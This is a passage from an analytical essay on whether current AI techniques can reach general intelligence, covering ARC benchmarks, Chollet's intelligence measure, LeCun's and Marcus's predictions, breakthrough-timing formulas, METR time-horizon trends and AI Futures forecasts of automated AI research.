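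This weakens any argument that a system can't have a world model because nobody designed one into it. In an experiment that Richens and Everitt cite, a small language model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to match. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model specifically to predict how agents' digital environments will respond. People can also disagree because they use the term "world model" differently. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that range from video generators to policies that contain a model only implicitly.

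But the theorems don't refute LeCun, because they apply to agents that are already general, and nobody has shown that current language models meet that condition for the physical world. They also don't explain how to train such an agent. Richens and Everitt stress that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. Richens and colleagues even see their result as a reason to build world models explicitly, since a general agent has to learn one anyway.

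### How the critics' predictions have fared

In a January 2022 interview, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this. But GPT-4 answered such questions easily a year later, as Aschenbrenner pointed out in 2024.

In 2023 LeCun argued that long answers from language models were bound to go wrong. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.1% and n = 10,000, that probability is about 0.005%. The formula holds only if a model can never recover from a mistake, but reasoning models correct their own errors and often do better when they write more.

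LeCun now emphasises skill in the physical world more than answering questions about it. His November remark about how quickly teenagers learn to drive remains a good objection. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only in limited areas, and they needed far more driving data than a teenager does. However, the objection concerns how much data a system needs, so it doesn't show that JEPA would do better.

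Marcus has made more specific predictions, and many have failed. In 2020 he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, published a list of GPT-3's mistakes. Given a story in which a person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead." Later models rarely make such mistakes. According to Aschenbrenner, GPT-3 overcame the obstacles that Marcus had identified after GPT-2, and GPT-4 overcame those he identified after GPT-3. Marcus replies that developers fix individual examples while the same kind of error returns elsewhere. He is partly right, since OpenAI's own figures show that Astra still makes things up. But he gave no error rate that would prove him wrong, so the prediction is hard to score.

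He did give a deadline in 2022, when he listed five things AI would not be able to do in 2029. They included following a film, cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, and reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description. It is too early to judge the list as a whole.

Marcus also predicted more broadly that networks would need symbolic tools, and in July 2025 he claimed that OpenAI's o3 had proved him right because it writes and runs code. He has a point, since the programs Astra wrote to solve ARC Prize's maze were explicit symbols and also a kind of world model. But that same month, experimental models from OpenAI and Google solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in ordinary language, without a formal proof checker, so networks can evidently do some difficult and exact reasoning without outside symbolic software. If a language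 model that writes its own programs counts as the hybrid Marcus wanted, existing techniques already provide the symbols.

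## Is learning from few examples the missing piece?

LeCun's remark about teenagers and driving is about how much practice a learner needs to become competent. François Chollet, the creator of the ARC benchmarks, based his definition of intelligence on that amount of practice. In his view, a system that does a thousand jobs well may still have little intelligence if it needed an enormous amount of data to learn each one.

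### Chollet's measure

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and treats skill as only the product of intelligence. Developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a task they know in advance, by building in knowledge of the task or training on unlimited examples. A high score on such a task is therefore weak evidence of how the system would perform on a new one.

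His measure compares what a learner achieves with what it had to work from. In simplified form,

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Value is how much we care about the task. Chollet defines the last three terms using the shortest program that solves the task:

- Priors are the share of that program that the learner already contains before training.
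- Experience is the relevant new information that training offers the learner, relative to the length of the program. If a slow learner has to see the same thing twice, it counts twice.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that the learner can't get from its starting state or from the simplest solution to the training examples. If that simple solution also passes the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the learner's intelligence.

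Suppose the shortest solution is 100 bits long. Two learners each start with 20 of those bits and reach full skill (1), and the difficulty is 0.5 for both. The first needs 30 bits of relevant information and the second needs 80. If we ignore value, the first scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1, and the second scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5.

Nobody can calculate this for a real system, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet offered the formula as a guide for designing tests. He rejected the idea of universal intelligence because people are good at only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. He recommended measuring AI on tasks that matter to people.

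Others, including *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), accept that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubt that it is the whole of it. Whether general intelligence requires efficient learning also depends on the definition. HLMI and the LEAP definition are based on what a system can do and what it costs to run, not how much data it needed. A very inefficient learner could meet either one if developers had enough data for every task. Efficiency becomes a requirement where data are scarce or missing, as in a job that few people do or a situation that has never come up before.

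### How much worse are models at learning?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, made the best-known version of this complaint in November 2025. He told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A model could win coding competitions, yet when asked to fix a bug it would introduce a second one, and when asked to fix the second it would bring back the first.

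He explained this by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Models are like the first student, only more so, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

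Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 146 million words by the age of 20. The ten trillion tokens of training text in LeCun's comparison are about 7.5 trillion words, roughly 50,000 times as many.

This ratio exaggerates the model's disadvantage. The model learns dozens of languages and a good part of every academic subject from that text, which no 20-year-old has done. The calculation also leaves out everything a person sees, and by LeCun's count a four-year-old has already taken in more bytes than the model. Sutskever's figure of ten hours of practice for a teenager to learn to drive doesn't include the many years the teenager has had to learn how objects move. It would be fairer to compare those ten hours with the training a model needs after pretraining.

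People may also start with a lot of knowledge from evolution. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. Since people learn these quickly too, he concludes that they have a better way of learning. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because evolution could have supplied general habits of reasoning that happen to suit mathematics.

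Sutskever thinks people have a robust value function, an internal sense of how well things are going. A learner driver notices a bad turn immediately, whereas in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model gets no signal until it has finished the task, which may take thousands of steps. But value functions are an existing technique (AlphaGo had one), and Sutskever said anything they make possible can also be done without them, only more slowly. He believes some deeper principle explains how people generalise, but he says he can't discuss his ideas about it publicly, so this part of his case is impossible to assess. His company had raised $3 billion to pursue new research, so he also has a commercial reason to say that scaling isn't enough.

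Some evidence suggests that existing networks can learn from much less data than usual. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by the independent researcher Vakde, describes training a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand ARC puzzles, with no internet text. After an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, it solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC's first version. But it scored only 7% on the second version, and Vakde regards sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples, as the most important unsolved problem in AI.

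### The three versions of ARC

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test learning from a handful of examples. A puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so that knowledge of language or culture gives no advantage.

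The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with simple games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | Up to about 20 minutes |
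| Early score by a leading model | 0% (GPT-3) | 3% (o3) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Later score | 87.5% (o3, 2024) | 54% (Poetiq's system, 2025) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) |

Astra's two scores come from the two harnesses discussed earlier. The company Poetiq scored 54% with a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize (2025) verified that score at a cost of $30 per puzzle.

Progress on the first version was slow for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, reaching only 5% by 2024 with GPT-4o, as Chollet noted in a statement quoted by Willison (2024). That year's competition winners reached 53.5% with test-time training, and in December o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. By 2026 the best models scored about 98%.

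ARC-AGI-2 was meant to be harder for such systems, and at first it was. A forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, cited o3's result as part of the evidence against AGI arriving soon. Poetiq scored 54% later the same year, which shows that a low score on a new benchmark is weak evidence of how the next model will do.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version, reports that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, though for many games six or more did, so a typical person may not finish every game. The rule for ARC-AGI-2 was similar. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) explains that at least two people had to solve each puzzle within two attempts, the same number a model gets.

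The third version measures efficiency directly. If a person's baseline for a level is h actions and the AI completes it in a actions, the AI's score for that level is roughly

(h ÷ a)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and later levels count for more. Since ARC Prize stops a run after about five times the human number of actions, any level that a model completes earns at least about 4%. The best launch score of 0.5% therefore means that models failed to finish almost all the levels, not that they finished them inefficiently.

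Six months later, with the more generous harness, Astra needed an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. But Astra's run at maximum effort cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they finished.

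### How Chollet explains the rise

Chollet regards the first five years of ARC as evidence against pure scaling. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he noted that GPT-4.5 was far larger than earlier models but scored only about 10% on ARC, compared with over 95% for people. But when reasoning models brought a sudden improvement, he said that o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models", and that everyone's intuitions about AI would have to change.

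He explains that o3 adapted while it was solving the problem, instead of only retrieving patterns from training. But *ARC-AGI-3*, a paper he co-wrote, argues that this ability requires the underlying model to know the field well and the field to have an exact way to check answers. It also argues that human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of the field in this way. That seems too strong. People also reason much better about subjects they know, so the difference is more plausibly one of degree.

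The paper also suggests that developers trained their models on huge numbers of ARC-like puzzles, deliberately or not. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, little in the test is new to it. As evidence, the paper cites a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number code for colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This shows that the training material included ARC data, but not how much of the score came from it.

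ARC-AGI-3 makes this harder by using hidden games that differ from the public ones, but doesn't rule it out. The action count covers only what a player does in the game, which is part of experience in Chollet's formula. What Astra brought from training counts as priors, which nobody outside OpenAI can measure. So Astra matched people on the part of the measure that ARC Prize can observe, but it may still be a far less efficient learner than people over its whole history.

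How much this matters depends on the purpose. Judging whether Astra is intelligent in Chollet's sense requires knowing its priors, but an employer needs to know only whether those priors, however much training they took, let it learn the next unfamiliar task quickly. An ARC score, high or low, can't settle that either if, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns, the test measures aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

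After Astra's result, ARC Prize named open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself as subjects for its next tests, which are different from learning a game's rules in a few moves. ARC Prize acknowledges that its target moves as AI improves. That is sensible for a research programme, but it makes ARC harder to use for deciding whether a piece is missing. If a harder version replaces each solved one, the series can keep showing a gap without showing that existing techniques can't close it. So far, existing techniques have closed each gap within a few years, and the last one within six months.

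Chollet's proposed remedy also uses existing techniques. The Decoder reports that he wants to combine deep learning, for fast pattern recognition, with symbolic search that builds a custom program for each new task. A small experiment supports this approach. Case and Danger built a system without a neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 competition with 24%, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. The size of the gain is uncertain because the 24% and 31.53% scores may not come from exactly the same puzzles.

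A better test of sample efficiency would also control the training data. Developers could leave a whole subject out of a model's training, then give the model and a group of students the same textbook and exercises and compare how quickly they learn. This would measure what Chollet and Sutskever are talking about, though it would be expensive for a frontier model.

### Do models only recombine what they have seen?

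A related objection is that language models can't produce anything new because they only recombine their training data. In one sense they do only recombine it, but a combination of known parts can itself be new. Every mathematical proof, for example, is a combination of known rules. If 100 known steps are available at each point, there are 10⁴⁰ possible chains of 20 steps, and a mathematician who proves a new theorem has found one of the few that work.

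The stronger version is that models succeed only on problems that closely resemble ones they have seen. Open mathematical problems are a good test of this because their solutions shouldn't be in the training data, but a model may find a forgotten solution instead of a new one. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, when it had only found solutions already in the literature.

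The claims of 2026 are much larger, and they come with different kinds of checking:

- In July, OpenAI stated that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. The company's statement is not an independent check.
- In September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. This too is the company's own claim, and the announcement alone doesn't establish it.
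- In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof uses, which outsiders can check by computer. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so the number of manuscripts is not a number of confirmed theorems.
- In November, Zvi, in *AI #196*, reported that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Zvi's newsletter is commentary, and a shorter version from the same company isn't independent confirmation either.

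Because the proof is in Lean, anyone who has the file can check its steps by computer. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis and that the file contains no unjustified assumptions. That takes expertise, but it doesn't require reading all 76,000 lines.

If even one of these major results holds up and its proof wasn't already in the literature, the strong version of the recombination claim is false. Chollet never quite held that version. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that models without reasoning can only retrieve and blend patterns, but that reasoning models can go further.

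However, these results don't refute the complaint about efficiency. Mathematics meets both of the paper's conditions, since models have read a great deal of it and software can check a proof exactly. Success can also take many expensive attempts. On one set of 68 open problems, Astra solved two in the benchmark run and five across all attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000. And a proof of an existing conjecture answers a question that someone else chose. Inventing a new theory or question would be better evidence of the open-ended innovation that ARC Prize wants to test next.

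### A proof that learning can't get there?

Iris van Rooij and colleagues made a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They argued that no practical method could learn human-like intelligence from data, however much data it had. If they are right, the sufficiency claim is false for any system that gets its abilities mainly by learning.

They imagined an engineer who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Her learning method has to produce a program of limited size that behaves acceptably at least slightly more often than chance. It also has to finish in a reasonable time, meaning that the time can't explode as the situations become more complex. The proof then runs as follows:

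1. Take a problem that computer scientists already believe to be intractable. Given a supply of examples, decide whether some short program predicts all of them perfectly or whether no such program does noticeably better than guessing.
2. Suppose the engineer's method exists, and run it on those examples.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. If it beats chance, a good short program exists. If it doesn't, none does.
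4. The method would therefore solve the intractable problem efficiently. Since that is believed to be impossible, the method can't exist.

Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. The second step gives the method examples from the hard problem, which can follow any pattern, so the step works only if the method has to succeed on every pattern. But the engineer needs a method that succeeds only on human behaviour, which is one pattern and may be much easier to learn.

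A short cipher program with a secret 128-bit key can turn messages into text that looks random. No known learner could predict that text from examples in a reasonable time, so no known learner can handle every short program. This limit doesn't show whether a learner can predict how people talk, because ordinary speech isn't encrypted.

The proof also uses no facts about people. The same reasoning would apply if the examples were labeled handwritten digits, which networks have been learning to read since the 1990s. The theorem describes how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, but the human level is a fixed target, so the theorem doesn't show how hard it is to reach.

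Guerzhoy pointed out that repairing the proof would require a definition of "human-like" precise enough to show that this particular pattern is hard to learn. The repair would also have to account for the assumptions built into a given learning system, because these determine which patterns it learns easily. Chollet made a similar point in 2019 about a theorem that no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Real problems aren't a random sample of possible ones, so a learner with suitable assumptions can do well on them. Until somebody shows that human behaviour is among the hard cases, the proof gives no reason to think existing techniques will fail.

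## From a missing breakthrough to a date

Even if general intelligence requires a breakthrough, researchers could find the missing method next year or not for a century. Sceptics often conclude that needing a breakthrough makes AGI too distant to worry about. Scott Alexander disputed this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), arguing that people who think language models can never become AGI should still expect a 25% chance of the next big advance within three to five years.

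### How long until the next big advance?

Alexander's estimate uses only the time since the last advance of the required size. If that advance came *a* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is

t / (a + t)

The formula assumes that today is a random point in the gap between the two advances, so the *a* years already past are equally likely to be any fraction of that gap. The next advance comes within *t* years if the whole gap is at most *a* + *t* years, which means the fraction already past is at least *a*/(*a* + *t*). The probability of this is 1 − *a*/(*a* + *t*) = *t*/(*a* + *t*).

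The transformer appeared in 2017, so *a* is 9. This gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. It also gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years, which the nine-year median alone doesn't show.

The answer depends heavily on which past advance the missing one resembles.

| Last advance of similar size | a | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
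|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 60% | 83% | 91% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 53% | 69% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 38% | 56% |
| First neural networks (1950s) | about 70 | 4% | 13% | 22% |

LeCun wants to keep deep learning and replace the language model, so a value of 9 suits his view. Marcus wants to add something to deep learning from outside it, so 16 is closer to his view. A value of 70 suits someone who thinks the field's basic approach was wrong from the start.

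Past progress in AI is a reason not to rely on the median. Astral Codex Ten lists no landmark between the multi-layer network of 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Someone using the formula in 1976 would have gotten a median date of 1985 for the next advance, and only a 21% chance that it would take until 2010 or later.

Today may not be a random point in the gap either. People are asking about the next breakthrough because the last one worked so well, which is more likely early in a gap than late. If so, the formula underestimates the wait. Alexander disagrees. Discoveries may get harder to make, but fields also attract more researchers, and he expects the two effects to roughly cancel. Since the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, he thinks the formula overestimates the wait and treats its answer as an upper bound.

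A more serious problem is that the formula gives the chance of any advance as large as the transformer, which may not be the one AGI needs. If the next such advance has a 50% chance of being the right one, the ten-year figure of 53% falls to about 26%, plus a little in case a second advance follows in time. General intelligence might also need two separate breakthroughs, say one for continual learning and one for learning from few examples. If the two are independent and researchers work on both at once, the chance of having both within ten years is 0.53², or 28%. One discovery could solve both problems, though, so the true figure would probably be higher.

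Developers then have to turn the new method into a working system. The first commercially successful transformer product, ChatGPT, came five years after the transformer. Alexander replies that developers spent most of those years building up computing power, which they now have. This reply is persuasive if the new method runs well on existing chips and learns from data that companies already hold. It is less persuasive if the method learns from robots, because nobody has as much data from robots as the internet provides for language models. If scaling takes *s* years, the chance of a finished system within *t* years becomes (t − s)/(a + t − s). For a = 9, three years of scaling lower the ten-year chance from 53% to 44%, and five years lower it to 36%.

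### Combining the two possibilities

Few people are certain whether existing techniques suffice. Someone who gives the sufficiency claim a probability *c* can combine a forecast for each case:

P(AGI within t years) = c × P(within t, if they suffice) + (1 − c) × P(within t, if they don't)

Here is an illustration with made-up inputs. If existing techniques suffice, let the wait follow an exponential distribution with a median of five years, so that the chance of AGI within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−t/5). If they don't, use Alexander's formula with three years of scaling. The chance of AGI within ten years is then:

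| Probability that existing techniques suffice | Missing advance like the transformer (a = 9) | Missing advance like the first neural networks (a = 70) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 40% | 56% | 35% |
| 0% | 44% | 9% |

Two people who completely disagree about the sufficiency claim differ by 31 percentage points if a = 9 and by 66 if a = 70. The median wait in the bottom row rises from 12 years to 73. So the dispute matters most to people who think the missing idea is of a very rare kind. Anyone who expects another transformer-sized idea every decade or so can be unsure about the claim and still have a usable forecast.

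Time passing without AGI is also evidence, because a long wait is more likely if a method is missing. Someone who started with a 40% probability that existing techniques suffice, and used a = 9, should lower it to about 23% after ten years without AGI.

### Dates from METR's time horizon

The five-year median in this example is invented. Forecasters usually get such a number by extending a trend, and the best-known trend is the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *T*:

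p = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^b)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, which puts *b* at about 0.6. On the same curve, the model would reach 95% success only on tasks of about two minutes, so a horizon of nearly five hours doesn't mean that people can leave it to do five hours of work unsupervised.

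If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it will grow from its current length *h* to a target *H* in d × log₂(H/h) months. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings, or four years at METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling. *METR Time Horizons* puts the more recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, which shortens that to two years. Starting instead from the best models' 80% horizon of about three hours adds nine months at this faster rate. Nobody knows whether a system with a one-year horizon would be generally intelligent, because the tasks used to measure the horizon have clear goals and don't require the model to learn a job.

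METR also said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. Some forecasters instead estimate a model's horizon from its score on a broader index of benchmarks. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used Anthropic's reported scores to estimate a horizon of 87 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That estimate relies on the past relationship between scores and horizons continuing beyond the range in which anyone has checked it.

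Records of real work give much shorter horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers' use of AI. The AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after he adjusted for unclear requests and broken tools, and about nine minutes long at Google. Horizons converted from index scores were 33 and 41 times as long.

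Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. If the benchmark horizon and the real one both doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by only about 20 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. Four months is a short period, but if this continues, the gap will keep growing and no fixed delay will correct the forecast.

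### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, tries to do better by modelling how AI speeds up its own development. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) an automated coder requires and when developers will have it.

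In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) anchored that requirement in three ways. The first is METR's time horizon, which they say has "huge weaknesses" because it's unclear which finite horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder. People also disagree about how fast the trend will speed up, which can change the date enormously.

Their favourite anchor is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version assumes that the extra speed grows exponentially. If uplift is *u* today and the extra part doubles every *d* months, the time until it reaches *U* is

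d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The part of the uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If today's uplift is 1.2, the date moves to May 2029, and if it is 4, to September 2027. With an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of ten months, the date is early 2030.

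All of those inputs are plausible, because uplift is hard to measure. METR's experiment, which compares developers working with and without AI, found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR (2026) called these results unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April, but METR (2026) had found an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic's contributors were also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implied more than double the research output per person. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

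The third anchor is AI companies' revenue, a rough sign of how useful customers find the models. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This total can accelerate even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic does. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises.

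The three anchors gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is only limited support, because all three anchors set the same quantity in one model and leave the rest of the model untested. The forecasters still disagreed in August, after each had weighed the anchors and other evidence.

| Automated coder | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
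|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three months later, their forecasts had shifted sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher, roughly a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, a milestone much closer to the usual definitions of AGI, would arrive before 2028. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030. Zvi gave it less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027.

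The main cause was a METR report that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. When they kept only the model's runs that matched the speedup, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Extrapolating from Anthropic's data on how much research it has automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating from staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028.

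These methods agree roughly, but most of them depend on recent data from one company. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Their dates have also swung back and forth. According to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the December 2025 version of the model predicted that the automated coder would arrive in May 2031. In August 2026 the group judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. Moving a forecast by years after one report may be a proper response to important news, but the forecast will probably move again.

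The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic has delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks and wants Congress to require every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. Outsiders can't verify the delay, and it is short compared with the ranges in the table. Four successive 90-day waits would add about a year.

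### Could AI find the missing method itself?

If AI takes over the research, a missing breakthrough might delay AGI much less than Alexander's formula implies. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share of work that an AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster the whole company moves, and Anthropic put that acceleration below a factor of two in its August risk report.

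METR then examined internal data at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on an index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate moved the AI Futures forecasts. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason for the faster improvement. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's warning threshold for automated research by July.

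That threshold requires two years of normal progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this conclusion on its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The company's August finding that AI had not doubled the pace was out of date within three months, but the November finding is partly a forecast.

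There are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers largely have to trust METR's judgement that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and was 1.4 with all developers' models included. If AI caused 80% of an acceleration of 1.4, AI's contribution would be about 1.3, which would have surprised forecasters much less.

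Other causes are possible. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because money also buys staff, data and experiments. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* accepts that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but says they can't explain why it has lasted. A breakthrough has had this effect before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found that reasoning models drove an earlier acceleration, which showed up on three of its four measures.

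Faster research also isn't necessarily more original. METR's interviews at Anthropic suggested that AI mostly assists people there and makes few fully autonomous contributions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR's view as that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. OpenAI's agents likewise rarely did high-level planning, though they did the equivalent of 3.1 working days for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

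A direct test supports the same conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases with a model that Anthropic has since replaced can't settle the question, but they suggest that the agents' weakness is in judging which ideas are worth pursuing, a skill needed to find a missing method. The AI Futures model gives a higher estimate of AI's judgement. In its median run that matches METR's estimate, AI already had the judgement of a typical researcher by September 2026, but this is inferred from the speed of progress, not measured.

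The recent results in mathematics don't help much here, because a new way of learning is far harder to check than a proof. Testing a new method can take a large training run, and the method may look useless at small scale. Agents can propose thousands of methods, but a laboratory has the computing power to try only a few at full size.

The earlier illustration, with a 40% probability that existing techniques suffice and a = 9, gave a 56% chance of AGI within ten years. If AI doubles the speed of work on existing techniques for the whole decade but doesn't help to find new ones, the five-year median falls to two and a half years and the overall chance rises to 64%. If AI also doubles the speed at which researchers find new methods, and scaling still takes three years, the chance rises to 74%. METR's evidence supports the first assumption much better than the second.

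## Whom to ask, and how to word the question

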